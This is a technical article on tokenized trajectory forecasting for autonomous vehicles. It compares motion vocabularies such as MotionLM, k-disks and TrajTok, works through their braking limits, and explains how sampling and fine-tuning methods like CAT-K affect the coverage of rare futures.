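*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same range, 128 bins, half-second steps and 13 values per axis, which give an acceleration limit of 6.75 m/s², the same as MotionLM's. The paper puts the limit at 3.6 m/s², at which a car would need 56 metres to stop from 20 m/s, 33 metres more than the car in the example. The lower figure probably comes from dividing by the time step once instead of twice, which gives the change of speed per step (about 3.4 m/s, or 3.6 m/s with the bin width rounded to 0.3 metres).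 An engineer who reuses a published vocabulary should recompute its limits from the bins.

They also trained one model with tokens on axes shared by the whole scene and another with tokens on each agent's own axes. With shared axes, the same manoeuvre gets different tokens depending on which way the agent faces. The average position error over eight seconds was 3.20 metres with shared axes and 3.13 metres with the agents' own. With a tenth of the training data, the errors were 4.11 and 3.84 metres, so using each agent's own axes helped more when data were scarce. Wang and colleagues say MotionLM uses shared axes, but Seff and colleagues align each path to the agent's own heading.

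Wang and colleagues also found a failure that comes with Verlet tokens. In fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases, their model got stuck repeating one token, most often number 84, the middle of the 169, which means "the same movement again". The agent then carried on regardless and could hit obstacles or the edge of the road.

No company has published the vocabulary of the forecaster in its deployed cars. The settings above come from research models, and Waymo's cars may use wider limits or no tokens of this type.

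### Templates taken from recorded driving

An engineer can also build the vocabulary by sampling short movements from recordings, instead of dividing a range into bins. *Trajeglish* (Philion, Peng and Fidler, 2023) did this with movements lasting a tenth of a second, each a change of position and heading. Its method, k-disks, picks a recorded movement at random, discards all the others within about 3.5 centimetres of it, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. To measure the distance between two movements, it places a box one metre square at the end of each and averages the distances between matching corners, so differences in heading count as well as differences in position.

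With 384 tokens, k-disks encoded paths with an average error of 1.2 centimetres, compared with 6.1 for k-means, a standard clustering method, and 14.1 for an even grid over position and heading. K-disks with 128 tokens had a lower error than any of the other methods with 512. Philion and colleagues explain that grids assign tokens to movements that hardly occur, and that their k-means ignored heading when it placed the clusters.

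K-disks also had fewer large errors. K-means reproduced more paths to within 2 centimetres, but it left a share of paths more than 5 centimetres off, whereas k-disks reproduced nearly all of them to within 6. For safety, avoiding large errors matters more than reproducing more paths to within 2 centimetres.

The ranking may not carry over to other data. *AutoVLA-D* (2026), which uses tokens for the self-driving car's own path, compared the two methods on recordings not used to build the vocabulary. With 384 tokens, the error four seconds ahead was 13.5 centimetres for k-disks and 8.6 for k-means. The step lengths and data differ from those of Philion and colleagues, so the error in centimetres from one study is of little use for judging a vocabulary built in another.

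Small errors in position can become large errors in acceleration when the time steps are short. If a path's error alternates between 1 centimetre ahead and 1 centimetre behind every tenth of a second, the path rebuilt from tokens has accelerations of up to 4 m/s² that the agent never made. Trajeglish had the best overall realism score in the 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which rates how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, but scored lower than earlier entries on speed and acceleration. To test whether rounding was the cause, Philion and colleagues trained a small network to restore the original headings from the tokens. It cut the average heading error from 0.58 to 0.33 degrees and slightly raised the score for motion. Rounding was therefore part of the problem, but probably not all of it.

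Half-second templates are now more common. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied k-disks to half-second pieces of path. Like MotionLM's greedy search, its tokenizer matches each piece from where the previous token ended, so errors do not add up. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) also uses half-second pieces but clusters them with k-means.

These templates do not limit braking the way MotionLM's tokens do, because each template describes a displacement rather than a change in displacement. A car that covered 10 metres in the last half second can take a 2-metre template next, whatever deceleration that implies. The drawback is that the vocabulary also allows a forecast in which a car stops instantly from 20 m/s, so the forecaster has to learn from the data that cars cannot do this.

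### Motion that nobody recorded

K-disks takes its templates from recordings, so no setting of the method can make it cover a movement that its data lack (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, *TrajTok*, 2025). A model can only approximate such a movement by the nearest token it has (*Flow-ERD*, 2026). K-disks may also miss rare movements that are in its data, because it stops after a set number of draws and is unlikely to draw them.

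Zhang and colleagues' tokenizer, TrajTok, builds its vocabulary from recorded data and a rule-based grid. It takes all the half-second pieces of path in the dataset and adds a mirror image of each. It then lays a grid over the possible end points, with cells of 10 by 5 centimetres for vehicles, and marks the cells in which a piece ends. A smoothing step drops marked cells whose surroundings are nearly empty, since their end points are probably noise, and adds empty cells whose surroundings are full. Each remaining cell becomes one token, which is either the average of the pieces that end there or, for an added cell, a smooth curve to its centre.

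Zhang and colleagues measured how vocabulary size affects the realism score by training SMART's model on part of the Waymo data with several sizes of each kind of vocabulary.

| Tokenizer | Tokens for vehicles | Tokens for pedestrians and for cyclists | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-disks | 1,024 | 1,024 each | 0.7414 |
| k-disks | 2,048 | 2,048 each | 0.7446 |
| k-disks | 3,072 | 3,072 each | 0.7429 |
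| TrajTok | 2,062 | 1,349 and 1,290 | 0.7533 |
| TrajTok | 8,040 | 3,001 and 2,798 | 0.7579 |
| TrajTok | 12,057 | 4,183 and 3,923 | 0.7554 |

(The paper's text and table disagree on which of the figures 3,001 and 2,798 belongs to pedestrians.)

For both kinds of vocabulary, a middle size works best. A larger vocabulary represents paths more precisely, but each token has fewer training examples and the model underfits. The layout seems to matter more than the size. TrajTok with 2,062 vehicle tokens beat k-disks with 2,048 by 0.0087, even though it had fewer tokens for pedestrians and cyclists. The largest difference between two sizes of the same tokenizer was 0.0046. Zhang and colleagues give only one score per setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between sizes is due to chance.

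On the full data, TrajTok scored 0.7852 in the 2025 challenge, compared with 0.7814 for a version of SMART with k-disks. Zhang and colleagues also changed the training loss and gave each type of road agent its own output layer, so the gain is not due to the vocabulary alone.

The results are weak evidence that TrajTok covers rare motion. The realism score compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic, and emergencies are rare in recordings, so a vocabulary that could not express them would score almost as well. The smoothing step adds only cells next to well-filled ones, so it fills small gaps in ordinary driving but can't add movements far from anything recorded. It also deletes isolated end points, which may be sensor errors or the few examples of a skid.

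A smaller vocabulary can also give more accurate forecasts. Wang and colleagues compared SMART's approach, which uses 2,048 template tokens, with their own 169 Verlet tokens and kept the rest of the model the same. With all the training data, the average error over eight seconds was 3.53 metres for the templates and 3.13 metres for the Verlet tokens. With a tenth of the data, the gap widened from 0.40 to 0.74 metres, as one would expect if large vocabularies need more examples. This does not conflict with the result of Zhang and colleagues, who measured realism rather than distance. Together, the two results mean that no single vocabulary size is best in general.

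A model that outputs continuous positions avoids the problem of missing tokens. According to *Flow-ERD*, though, it has to learn from the data which movements are possible. If it outputs an implausible movement and receives it back as input, it may drift further from the states it was trained on than a token model would.

### Tokens for acceleration and turning

A third approach describes what the driver does instead of where the vehicle goes. *KiGRAS* (Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives each token an acceleration and a yaw rate (how fast the heading changes). Combining 63 accelerations from −5 to 5 m/s² with 63 yaw rates from −1.5 to 1.5 radians per second makes 3,969 tokens. A bicycle model, a simple set of equations that treats a vehicle as having one front and one rear wheel, turns the tokens into a path. To convert a recorded path into tokens, the tokenizer searches for the accelerations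 and yaw rates that best reproduce the next few positions, keeps the first pair, rounds it to the nearest token and moves on one step.

They argue that this design rules out impossible movements, such as a car jumping sideways, and gives the same action the same token whatever the agent's speed. However, the tokens allow less braking than MotionLM's. At their limit of 5 m/s², a car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so they would put the car in the example nearly 18 metres too far along the road. Zhao and colleagues chose the limits to cover normal driving, and their model took first place in the Sim Agents challenge even though its vocabulary cannot express an emergency stop.

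Variants of the idea space the values differently. *DAP* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses acceleration and curvature for the self-driving car's own path. Speed v is the distance between successive positions divided by the time step Δt. Acceleration is the change in v divided by Δt, and curvature is the change in heading divided by v·Δt, with a small minimum for v to avoid dividing by zero when the car is stopped. The curvature values are closer together near zero, where most driving happens. With A acceleration values, the token number is the curvature index times A plus the acceleration index.

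These formulas calculate speed from distance, so the speed is never negative. A car that backs straight out of a parking space gets the same tokens as one that pulls straight forward. This rarely matters for a robotaxi's own plan, but it would be a serious fault in a vocabulary for other road users.

*SHRED* (2026), which trains simulated road users without recorded examples, uses a very small grid of 49 actions for cyclists. The grid combines seven accelerations (0, ±0.5, ±2 and ±5 m/s²) with seven steering angles. The uneven spacing of the accelerations gives fine control near zero and still reaches the extremes. A braking limit of 5 m/s² is more reasonable for a bicycle than for a car.

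### Learned codebooks

A neural network can also learn the vocabulary. In *NativeDrive*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to compress each second of the self-driving car's path into four lists of numbers. They replace each list with the nearest of 2,048 entries in a learned codebook, and a decoder turns the four entries back into a path. They train the system to reconstruct the original path accurately.

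The learned codebook reconstructed paths with an average error of 1.4 centimetres, compared with 4.9 for a vocabulary of clustered templates. It also led to better driving plans when used with the same model, scoring 88.1 on the NAVSIM planning benchmark, compared with 86.6 for the clustered templates. The benchmark score combines collision avoidance, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

However, Fan and colleagues conclude that reconstruction error alone does not reliably predict planning quality. Waypoints written out as text had an error of 3.7 centimetres, less than the clustered templates, but a planning score of only 82.6. Adding a second set of codes to capture what the first had missed improved the reconstruction, but the planning score fell to 84.1. An engineer can use reconstruction error to reject a vocabulary that cannot express a movement, but not to choose between two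 that can.

Wu and colleagues decided against a learned vocabulary for SMART because it needs a lot of data, and a tokenizer trained on too little becomes biased towards its training set. Zhang and colleagues raise much the same objection to k-disks, the method Wu and colleagues chose instead. A learned codebook is also harder to assess for safety because its entries have no fixed physical meaning. Assessors can calculate MotionLM's braking ceiling from four published settings: the range, the number of bins, the number of values per axis and the time step. They can find a codebook's ceiling only by passing hard-braking paths through the encoder and decoder and checking the output.

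The table sets out the braking limits of the vocabularies described so far.

| Vocabulary | One token stands for | Number of tokens | Hardest braking it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionLM, Seff and colleagues | A change in the half-second displacement | 169 | 6.75 m/s² along one axis |
| Trajeglish, Philion and colleagues | A recorded movement of 0.1 seconds | 384 | No fixed limit |
| TrajTok, Zhang and colleagues | A half-second movement to one grid cell | 8,040 for vehicles | No fixed limit |
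| KiGRAS, Zhao and colleagues | An acceleration and a yaw rate | 3,969 | 5 m/s² |
| *SHRED*, cyclists only | An acceleration and a steering angle | 49 | 5 m/s² |
| NativeDrive, Fan and colleagues | A learned code, four per second | 2,048 | Known only by testing |

### Checks to run before training

All of these checks need only the tokenizer and some paths, so an engineer can run them in an afternoon, before any training. The basic operation is to encode a path as tokens, decode them back into a path, and compare the result with the original.

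**Reconstruction error by agent type and manoeuvre.** An average over all paths mostly reflects cars going straight or standing still. The engineer should therefore split recordings by agent type and manoeuvre, and look at the worst cases in each group as well as the mean. Waymo's benchmark sorts paths into eight classes, such as left turn, right U-turn and stationary. These are a convenient start, but they describe only direction, so hard braking and swerving need their own groups. The error should also keep its sign, because a path reconstructed 5 metres too long is more dangerous to a car behind than one reconstructed 5 metres too short.

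The recordings must be new to the tokenizer. In *AutoVLA-D*, k-disks with 384 tokens had an error four seconds ahead of 10.8 centimetres on the training data and 13.5 on new data, and k-means had a similar gap. Evenly spaced bins for each dimension had an error of 3.1 centimetres on both, but they had the advantage of using three tokens per step instead of one. The bins also cover only the 1st to 99th percentiles of the training data, so they exclude the fastest speeds and sharpest changes of heading, and a low average error can hide this omission.

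Philion and colleagues also checked whole scenes. They converted every road agent's path into tokens, then compared how often two agents' boxes overlapped in the tokenized scenes and in the original recordings. With 384 tokens, the conversion added no false collisions. The same test can count the near-misses that disappear in conversion. A forecaster trained on scenes without them would learn that road users leave each other more room than they do.

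**Coverage of rare motion.** Recordings contain few emergencies, so the engineer should write test paths by hand from the hazard list. Four paths are a reasonable minimum.

The first is a car braking from 20 m/s at 9 m/s². The engineer should look for an overshoot and for a path that backs up. If MotionLM's tokens fail, they are easy to fix. Using 17 values per axis instead of 13 would give 289 tokens, raise the ceiling to 9 m/s² and reproduce the example to within 14 centimetres. Uneven spacing, as in *SHRED*, would also work. Changes of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 bins in each direction would keep the total at 169 tokens, raise the ceiling to about 10 m/s² and keep the error in the example below about 0.3 metres.

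The second path is a swerve, such as moving 1.75 metres sideways within a second. This takes about 7 m/s² of sideways acceleration, first one way and then the other, which is close to the tyres' limit. MotionLM's tokens can express this swerve because the sideways displacement changes by only about three bins from one half-second step to the next. Vocabularies that limit the yaw rate or steering angle need testing at several speeds, since a given yaw rate turns a slow vehicle much more sharply than a fast one.

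The third is a vehicle reversing. MotionLM and TrajTok can both express this, because MotionLM's range is symmetrical and TrajTok's vehicle grid extends 5 metres backwards per half second. A vocabulary of sampled templates can express it only if the sample included reversing vehicles, and the curvature formulas of Ye and colleagues cannot express it.

The fourth is a towed vehicle at an angle to its direction of travel, like the pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix. MotionLM can represent the path of the pickup's centre, but it outputs only positions, so the software has to infer the heading. If the software used the direction of travel, the heading would be wrong. When a pickup 5.5 metres long and 2 metres wide sits at 20 degrees to its path, the corners that another car would hit reach about 0.9 metres further out on each side than the forecast would show.

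TrajTok's tokens include a heading, but only one for each end point. Consider a towed pickup moving at 10 m/s, at 20 degrees to its own body. Each half second, it ends at a point that a normally driven car could reach only by turning through 40 degrees, which would need about 1.4 g of grip. Almost no recorded vehicle ends there, so the grid has no token for that point, and if one towed vehicle did, the smoothing step would probably remove it. Acceleration and yaw-rate tokens can't represent this motion either, because a bicycle model ties the direction of travel to the heading. A practical solution for towed vehicles may be a separate rule that copies the tow truck's motion.

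**Left-right symmetry.** An engineer can mirror every test path and encode both versions as tokens, and the errors should be the same for both. K-disks fails this test to some degree because it samples at random from asymmetric data. In countries that drive on the right, right turns at junctions are usually tighter than left turns, so a vocabulary built from American recordings may lack the tight left turns of British roads. MotionLM uses symmetrical bins, and TrajTok mirrors its data.

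Even a vocabulary designed to be symmetrical needs this check. The vehicle grid settings published by Zhang and colleagues extend 1.5 metres to one side and 4.5 metres to the other, so wide movements to one side would have no mirror image on the other. This may be a misprint, because the same two numbers are the forward limits of the pedestrian grid. Anyone who copies the table into code would also copy the error.

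Tracking errors in recordings can make a vehicle appear to leap sideways, and a tokenizer that samples from recordings may include the leap as a noise token. Zhang and colleagues found k-disks tokens that end far behind or beside the agent, where no vehicle could get in half a second. Wang and colleagues excluded the background road agents in Waymo's data from part of their model's training because those tracks were too noisy. If the forecaster picks a noise token, the agent jumps to a place it could not have reached, and every later step starts from there.

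To find such tokens, the engineer can draw each one as a movement, list those that need more grip than tyres have, and count how often each occurs in new recordings. Tokens that are both impossible and unused can be removed. Rare but possible ones should be checked against the recordings they came from, because a skidding car and a tracking error can produce the same half second of motion. With a few thousand tokens, one person can probably review all the doubtful cases.

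## Training the model and sampling futures from it

After the tokenizer converts recorded paths into strings of tokens, engineers can train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. To make a forecast, the software uses the network to sample the next token for every agent, adds these tokens to the strings, and repeats until the forecast is complete. MotionLM does this for 16 steps of half a second each. Each complete sampled future is a rollout. The software generates many rollouts and condenses them into a few modes for the planner.

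### The encoder and the decoder

MotionLM has two networks. The scene encoder takes in the road graph, the traffic lights and the agents' recent tracks, and converts each item, such as one stretch of lane marking, into a vector (a list of numbers). It then applies attention, which adds to each vector a weighted average of the others, with weights that the network computes from the vectors. The first layer also condenses the items into 92 vectors, so that later layers have less to process.

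For each agent and time step, the decoder outputs a probability for each of the 169 tokens in the vocabulary. It computes these probabilities from the scene vectors and the tokens of all the modelled agents at earlier steps. A mask hides the tokens of the current and later steps.

MotionLM has about nine million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When Seff and colleagues tried 27 million, the model overfitted the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. None of its six forecasts came close to what happened for 61 per cent of interacting pairs of road users, compared with 50 per cent for the nine-million version. A model with 300,000 parameters was too small and missed 60 per cent of pairs.

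Larger models need more data. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of up to 118 million parameters to find the best model size and number of training examples for a given amount of computation. According to their fits, when computation doubles, the model should be about 55 per cent larger and train on about 36 per cent more examples. For the same computation, the best size for a forecaster was about 50 times smaller than for a language model. They suspect that a forecaster needs more data for its size because driving logs contain so few uncommon manoeuvres.

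### Splitting up the probability of a scene

Let S be the scene, A₁ the tokens of all the agents at step 1, and so on. The probability of a complete eight-second future is a product over the time steps:

P(A₁, …, A₁₆ | S) = P(A₁ | S) × P(A₂ | A₁, S) × … × P(A₁₆ | A₁, …, A₁₅, S)

This is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. Within one step, MotionLM makes a simplifying assumption, which is that the N agents choose their tokens independently, given everything that happened before. If aₜⁿ is the token of agent n at step t, then:

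P(Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S) = P(aₜ¹ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S) × … × P(aₜᴺ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

The assumption greatly reduces computation. Eight agents have 169⁸ combinations of next tokens, about 7 × 10¹⁷, but the decoder needs to output only eight lists of 169 probabilities. Seff and colleagues justify the assumption by human reaction times, since an unimpaired driver generally takes at least half a second to release the accelerator after the car ahead brakes.

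Suppose driver B and pedestrian P are both waiting, and each has a 0.5 probability of starting in the next half second. Because the model samples their moves independently within a step, both start in a quarter of the rollouts, even if in reality one always waves the other through. At the next step, the model takes both starts into account, so B can brake again before either has gone far.

The assumption that agents' tokens can be drawn separately at each step is harder to defend when agents respond to something the model does not predict. MotionLM receives the traffic lights' history but does not forecast their next state. If a light is about to change, a car waiting on one road and a car approaching on the other both depend on it, but the model draws their tokens separately, so both cars will enter the junction in some rollouts. Trajeglish, by Philion and colleagues, instead lets the agents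 choose in turn within each step, each with the earlier choices as input. This is slower because the decoder has to run once per agent at every step.

Seff and colleagues found that removing the exchange of information between steps raised the share of validation scenes with overlapping paths by 38 per cent, from 2.92 to 4.04 per cent. Real road users seldom collide, so most of the overlaps that occur even with the exchange are probably forecasting errors, though a few may come from the test itself, which infers headings from positions.

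Letting the agents exchange information twice a second instead of once lowered the miss rate of a single model from 0.501 to 0.494, about the same as the difference between two separately trained copies of the model. Exchanging information more often than that would probably not lower the miss rate much further.

### Training on recorded paths

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 3.0 if it was 0.05. The average loss over many scenes is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. If half the drivers at a T-junction turn left and half turn right, the best prediction is 0.5 for each, whereas squared error favoured a path into the wall. A token model therefore needs no preset anchors to represent several modes.

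During training, the decoder always receives the recorded tokens up to the current step, even where it would have predicted something else. This method, called teacher forcing, is fast because the network can process all the steps of a recording at once, without sampling.

In use, there is no recording of the future, so the decoder receives its own earlier tokens instead. After a few imperfect tokens, a simulated cyclist may be half a metre outside the lane and at an odd angle, a state that few recordings contain. The next prediction is then likely to be worse and may take the cyclist further off course. This mismatch between the states in training and those that the model's own outputs lead to is called covariate shift, and the resulting growth in error is called compounding error.

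Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 1 per cent chance of choosing a bad token at each step. If every step started from a recorded state, a 16-step forecast would contain 0.16 bad steps on average. If a bad token instead puts the agent in an unfamiliar state and makes every later step bad too, 15 per cent of rollouts go wrong and the average rises to 1.3 bad steps. In this second case, the average grows roughly with the square of the forecast's length when the error rate is small.

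Seff and colleagues acknowledge that MotionLM has this weakness in theory but report good results over eight seconds. One reason may be the tokenizer's greedy search, which lets the training paths stray slightly from the recorded ones and then corrects them. *UniMM* (2025) argues that this trains the model on drift like its own. It suggests that much of the lead token models had over models with continuous outputs came from this side effect and not from the tokens themselves. However, the tokenizer's paths drift by only a few centimetres, while a rollout can stray by metres.

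### Drawing rollouts and grouping them

At each step the software draws one token per agent according to the decoder's probabilities. Seff and colleagues use top-p (nucleus) sampling. With p set to 0.95, the software keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95, and draws from that set. This stops the model from occasionally drawing an implausible token, which would spoil the rest of the rollout.

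The best results came from training eight copies of the model and drawing 512 rollouts from each, 4,096 in all. The software then groups the rollouts into the six forecasts that Waymo's benchmark allows. It finds the rollout with the most others close to it, makes that one the centre of a group, sets the group aside and repeats until it has six centres. K-means, a standard clustering method, then adjusts the centres. For a pair of agents, a rollout belongs to a group only if both paths are close to the centre's paths. Each group's probability is its share of the rollouts.

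Sampling from several separately trained copies of a model improves forecasts more than drawing extra rollouts from one copy. With 512 rollouts from one model, the miss rate for interacting pairs was 0.494. With eight rollouts from each of eight models, 64 in total, it was 0.434. The copies make different errors, so a manoeuvre that one copy underrates may get a reasonable probability from another. However, the car has to store and run all eight models.

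Baniodeh and colleagues varied the number of rollouts from 8 to 1,024 and found that a small model with many rollouts can match a larger one with few. Beyond a certain point, improving results takes less compute with the larger model than with more rollouts from the small one.

### How rare futures disappear

A forecast built from samples contains only the futures that the software drew. If a future has probability q and the software draws n rollouts, the chance that none of them contains it is (1 − q)ⁿ. With a probability of 1 per cent and 32 rollouts, that chance is 0.99³², or 72 per cent. The table lists these chances alongside the time that Seff and colleagues measured for one model forecasting two agents, and that model's miss rate.

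| Rollouts | Chance that a 1% future is absent | Chance that a 0.1% future is absent | Time | Miss rate, interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 98% | 20 ms | 0.556 |
| 32 | 72% | 97% | 28 ms | 0.527 |
| 64 | 53% | 94% | 44 ms | 0.511 |
| 128 | 28% | 88% | 76 ms | 0.502 |
| 256 | 8% | 77% | 138 ms | 0.497 |
| 512 | 0.6% | 60% | Not published | 0.494 |

At 128 rollouts, more than a quarter of forecasts would lack a future with a 1 per cent probability, such as an oncoming driver running the red light. Futures this rare have little effect on an average, so the miss rate hardly changes after 128 rollouts, and an engineer who looked only at the miss rate might stop there.

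A future with a 0.1 per cent probability matters too, because that was roughly the braking threshold when hitting someone is a thousand times worse than a false alarm. The software needs about 3,000 rollouts to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing such a future at least once. Each extra rollout took about half a millisecond, so 3,000 would take about 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres. Newer processors are faster, but a busy junction has many more than two agents to simulate.

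Drawing a rare future once is not enough to estimate its probability. In 512 rollouts, a future with a 1 per cent probability turns up about five times on average, but it could easily turn up anywhere from one to nine times, giving an estimate between 0.2 and 1.8 per cent. Chai and colleagues raised this objection to sampling in 2019, and it still applies.

Top-p sampling also removes futures, and extra rollouts cannot recover them. With p = 0.95, it discards up to 5 per cent of the probability at every step. In the worst case, only 0.95¹⁶, or 44 per cent, is left after 16 steps, and the software can never draw the token sequences that made up the other 56 per cent.

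The real loss is usually much milder. Most discarded tokens are close neighbours of common ones, such as the same movement slightly faster or further to the left, so an agent can take the neighbour instead and be in almost the same place a step later. Most of the missing strings are therefore small variations on paths that are still available. The software also often discards less than 5 per cent of the probability, because the last token it keeps can take the total well past 0.95.

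The exception is an agent with one very likely token and a small, steady chance of doing something else. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and at every step the decoder gives "stand still" a probability of 0.96 and the tokens for stepping out a combined 0.04. Standing still passes the 0.95 mark by itself, so the software discards all the other tokens. The decoder's probabilities imply a 48 per cent chance that she steps out within eight seconds (1 − 0.96¹⁶), but she does so in none of the rollouts. Engineers can test for this fault by comparing how often stationary agents start to move in rollouts and in recordings.

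Top-K sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens however the probability is spread, would probably keep her steps into the road. In *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that keeping more tokens made simulated traffic less realistic in easy scenes and more realistic in difficult ones, so they keep more when the decoder's probabilities are more evenly spread. Their formula has a nominal range of 16 to 80 tokens, but as published it never gives fewer than 48. It still raised the realism score on the validation data from 0.7654, with a fixed 32 tokens, to 0.7670.

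The grouping step can also lose a rare future that the software sampled. A future with a 1 per cent probability appears in about 41 of 4,096 rollouts, but there are only six groups. Ordinary driving can take up several of them, because two cars going straight on at 10 and 12 m/s are 16 metres apart after eight seconds. If the 41 rollouts do not get their own group, k-means adds them to the nearest one, and their probability goes to a path they do not resemble. The software can avoid this loss by checking the self-driving car's planned path against all the rollouts before it groups them.

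### Fine-tuning on the model's own rollouts

One way to address covariate shift is to train the model on states that its own rollouts reach, but each of those states needs a correct next token. Human experts could choose these tokens, but not for millions of simulated scenes. Software could instead pick the token that leads back towards the recorded path, but this fails when the rollout has taken a different turning. If the recorded car turned left and the simulated car went straight on, that token would send the simulated car across the junction towards the recorded path.

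Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, solved this with a method called CAT-K, for "closest among top K". It keeps the rollouts near the recording without copying it:

1. Train the model on recorded paths in the usual way until it stops improving.
2. Take a recorded scene and put every agent at its recorded starting point.
3. For each agent, find the K tokens that the model considers most likely. K was 32 out of 2,048 in the version they entered in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge.
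4. From those K, choose the token that ends closest to the agent's next recorded position, and move the agent there.
5. Search the whole vocabulary for the token that would have brought the agent closest to that recorded position, and store it as the correct answer for this step.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 to the end of the scene, then train the model to predict the stored answers from the states that the rollout reached.

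If the recorded car turned left, the 32 likeliest tokens will normally include a left turn, so the rollout turns left too. It drifts from the recorded path only as far as the model's likely tokens force it to, and the model learns to correct that drift from the stored answers. When K is the size of the whole vocabulary, CAT-K becomes ordinary training on recorded paths, and when K is 1, the model always takes its likeliest token. On a validation sample of 880 scenes, K = 5 lowered the realism score from 0.7581 to 0.7423, while values from 16 to 64 raised it to between 0.7602 and 0.7617. Sampling freely among the five likeliest tokens gave a much lower score, 0.6478.

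In the 2024 challenge, a model with 7 million parameters scored 0.7702 after CAT-K, compared with 0.7614 for a 102-million-parameter model of the same design. Part of this difference came from tuning, since Zhang, Karkus and colleagues also tuned the small model thoroughly without CAT-K and it reached 0.7671. CAT-K therefore added 0.0031, which is more than the 0.0023 that the original designers gained by making the model 14 times larger.

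CAT-K works as intended only when the recorded manoeuvre is among the model's likely choices. If a driver makes a U-turn that the model ranks as unlikely, the rollout continues along the road, and the training targets become abrupt corrections that no driver would make. The method therefore probably helps least with rare manoeuvres, which are especially important for a forecaster to learn.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning

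CAT-K still trains the model one token at a time, while collisions and departures from the road are properties of a whole rollout. Reinforcement learning can use these properties directly by generating complete rollouts, scoring each one, and raising the probabilities of the tokens in rollouts that scored well.

Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, used the challenge's realism score as the reward. Their training raises the probability of a rollout if its score is above 0.77, about the model's average, and lowers it otherwise. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. They put this stage between two rounds of CAT-K, because reinforcement learning alone made the model forget some of what it had learned from recordings. The result scored 0.7858 in the 2025 challenge, compared with 0.7846 for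 CAT-K alone and 0.7814 for the original model. (Waymo changed the score in 2025, so only results from the same year are comparable.)

The gain is small and easily lost. In tests on 2 per cent of the validation data, three standard reinforcement methods made the model worse than CAT-K alone, and moving the threshold from 0.77 to 0.76 or 0.78 removed the benefit. The reward was also the ranking metric, so a higher rank is weak evidence that the traffic the model generates is better in other respects.

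Wang, Chen and colleagues used their own reward, which combines closeness to the recording with a penalty for collisions. Their method raised the original small model's 2024 score from 0.7591 to 0.7675, almost the same as the 0.7671 that careful tuning achieved without reinforcement learning. It raised a CAT-K model's score by 0.0001. The reward multiplies the closeness term by −1 when a collision occurs, with the odd side effect that a simulated car that collides is penalized less the farther it is from its recorded path.

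All of these methods aim to make simulated traffic realistic, which is a different job from forecasting. Rewarding rollouts without collisions trains a model to predict that other road users avoid trouble, but a forecaster has to give careless driving an accurate probability. *Flow-ERD* provides some evidence that fine-tuning narrows the range of futures. It measures diversity as the average distance between rollouts of the same scene, adjusted for the type of agent. Diversity fell from 0.166 in the original small model to 0.149 with CAT-K and 0.151 with *RLFTSim* (2026), another method that uses the realism score as its reward. Some of the lost diversity was surely error, since rollouts that drift also count as diverse. Before using a fine-tuned model as a forecaster, an engineer should check that the probabilities it gives to rare manoeuvres still match how often they occur in recordings.

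Fine-tuning on rollouts cannot repair a gap in the recordings. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, point out that the recording car's sensors miss much of what other drivers can see. A driver may brake for an obstacle that a lorry hides from the recording car, and in the data this looks like a stop for no reason. A model trained on such data sometimes stops simulated cars on an empty road. The researchers leave the model unchanged and add a second network that scores the candidate tokens at every step. The software multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows with its score, then samples a token. This reduced collisions in simulation by 31.2 per cent and traffic violations by 33.2 per cent.

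In a simulator, a stop without a cause is a fault. A forecaster in a car has only a partial view, like the recording car, so it should give unexplained stops some probability, because the car ahead may be braking for something the sensors cannot detect. Correcting the forecaster to remove these stops could make it overconfident that the road ahead is clear.

### Tokens, mixtures and flow models

Token models now have two serious alternatives, neither of which needs a vocabulary. A continuous mixture model outputs a set of weighted bell curves over positions, much as *MultiPath* did, but one time step at a time. A flow-matching model starts from random numbers and uses a network to change them in small steps until they form a plausible sequence of movements. Diffusion models work similarly.

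*Flow-ERD* uses flow matching to generate two seconds of movement for every agent, carries out the first half second, and starts again from the new scene. Vehicles and cyclists move according to equations that rule out sideways sliding, while pedestrians can move in any direction. These equations would also fail for the towed pickup in Phoenix. A second training stage brings the distribution of the model's own rollouts closer to the recorded one. The table compares the model with others, with realism measured on the 2025 test data and diversity on a sample of the validation data.

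| Model | Output | Realism score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Tokens | 0.7814 | 0.166 |
| TrajTok | Tokens | 0.7852 | 0.159 |
| *UniMM* | Continuous mixture | 0.7829 | 0.151 |
| *Flow-ERD*, first stage only | Flow matching | 0.7845 | 0.186 |
| SMART after CAT-K | Tokens | 0.7846 | 0.149 |
| SMART after *RLFTSim* | Tokens | 0.7857 | 0.151 |
| *Flow-ERD*, both stages | Flow matching | 0.7878 | 0.168 |

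Before fine-tuning, the best token model was slightly more realistic than the flow model, but the flow model's futures were clearly more varied. After fine-tuning, the flow model was both more realistic and more varied. Its second stage can also trade a little realism for variety. One such setting raised diversity on the validation sample from 0.168 to 0.183 and lowered realism from 0.7876 to 0.7869. In one scene where nearly all of SMART's rollouts went straight, that setting also produced the rare U-turns. The setting gives uncommon futures more weight than they have in the data, so its probabilities no longer estimate how often each future occurs.

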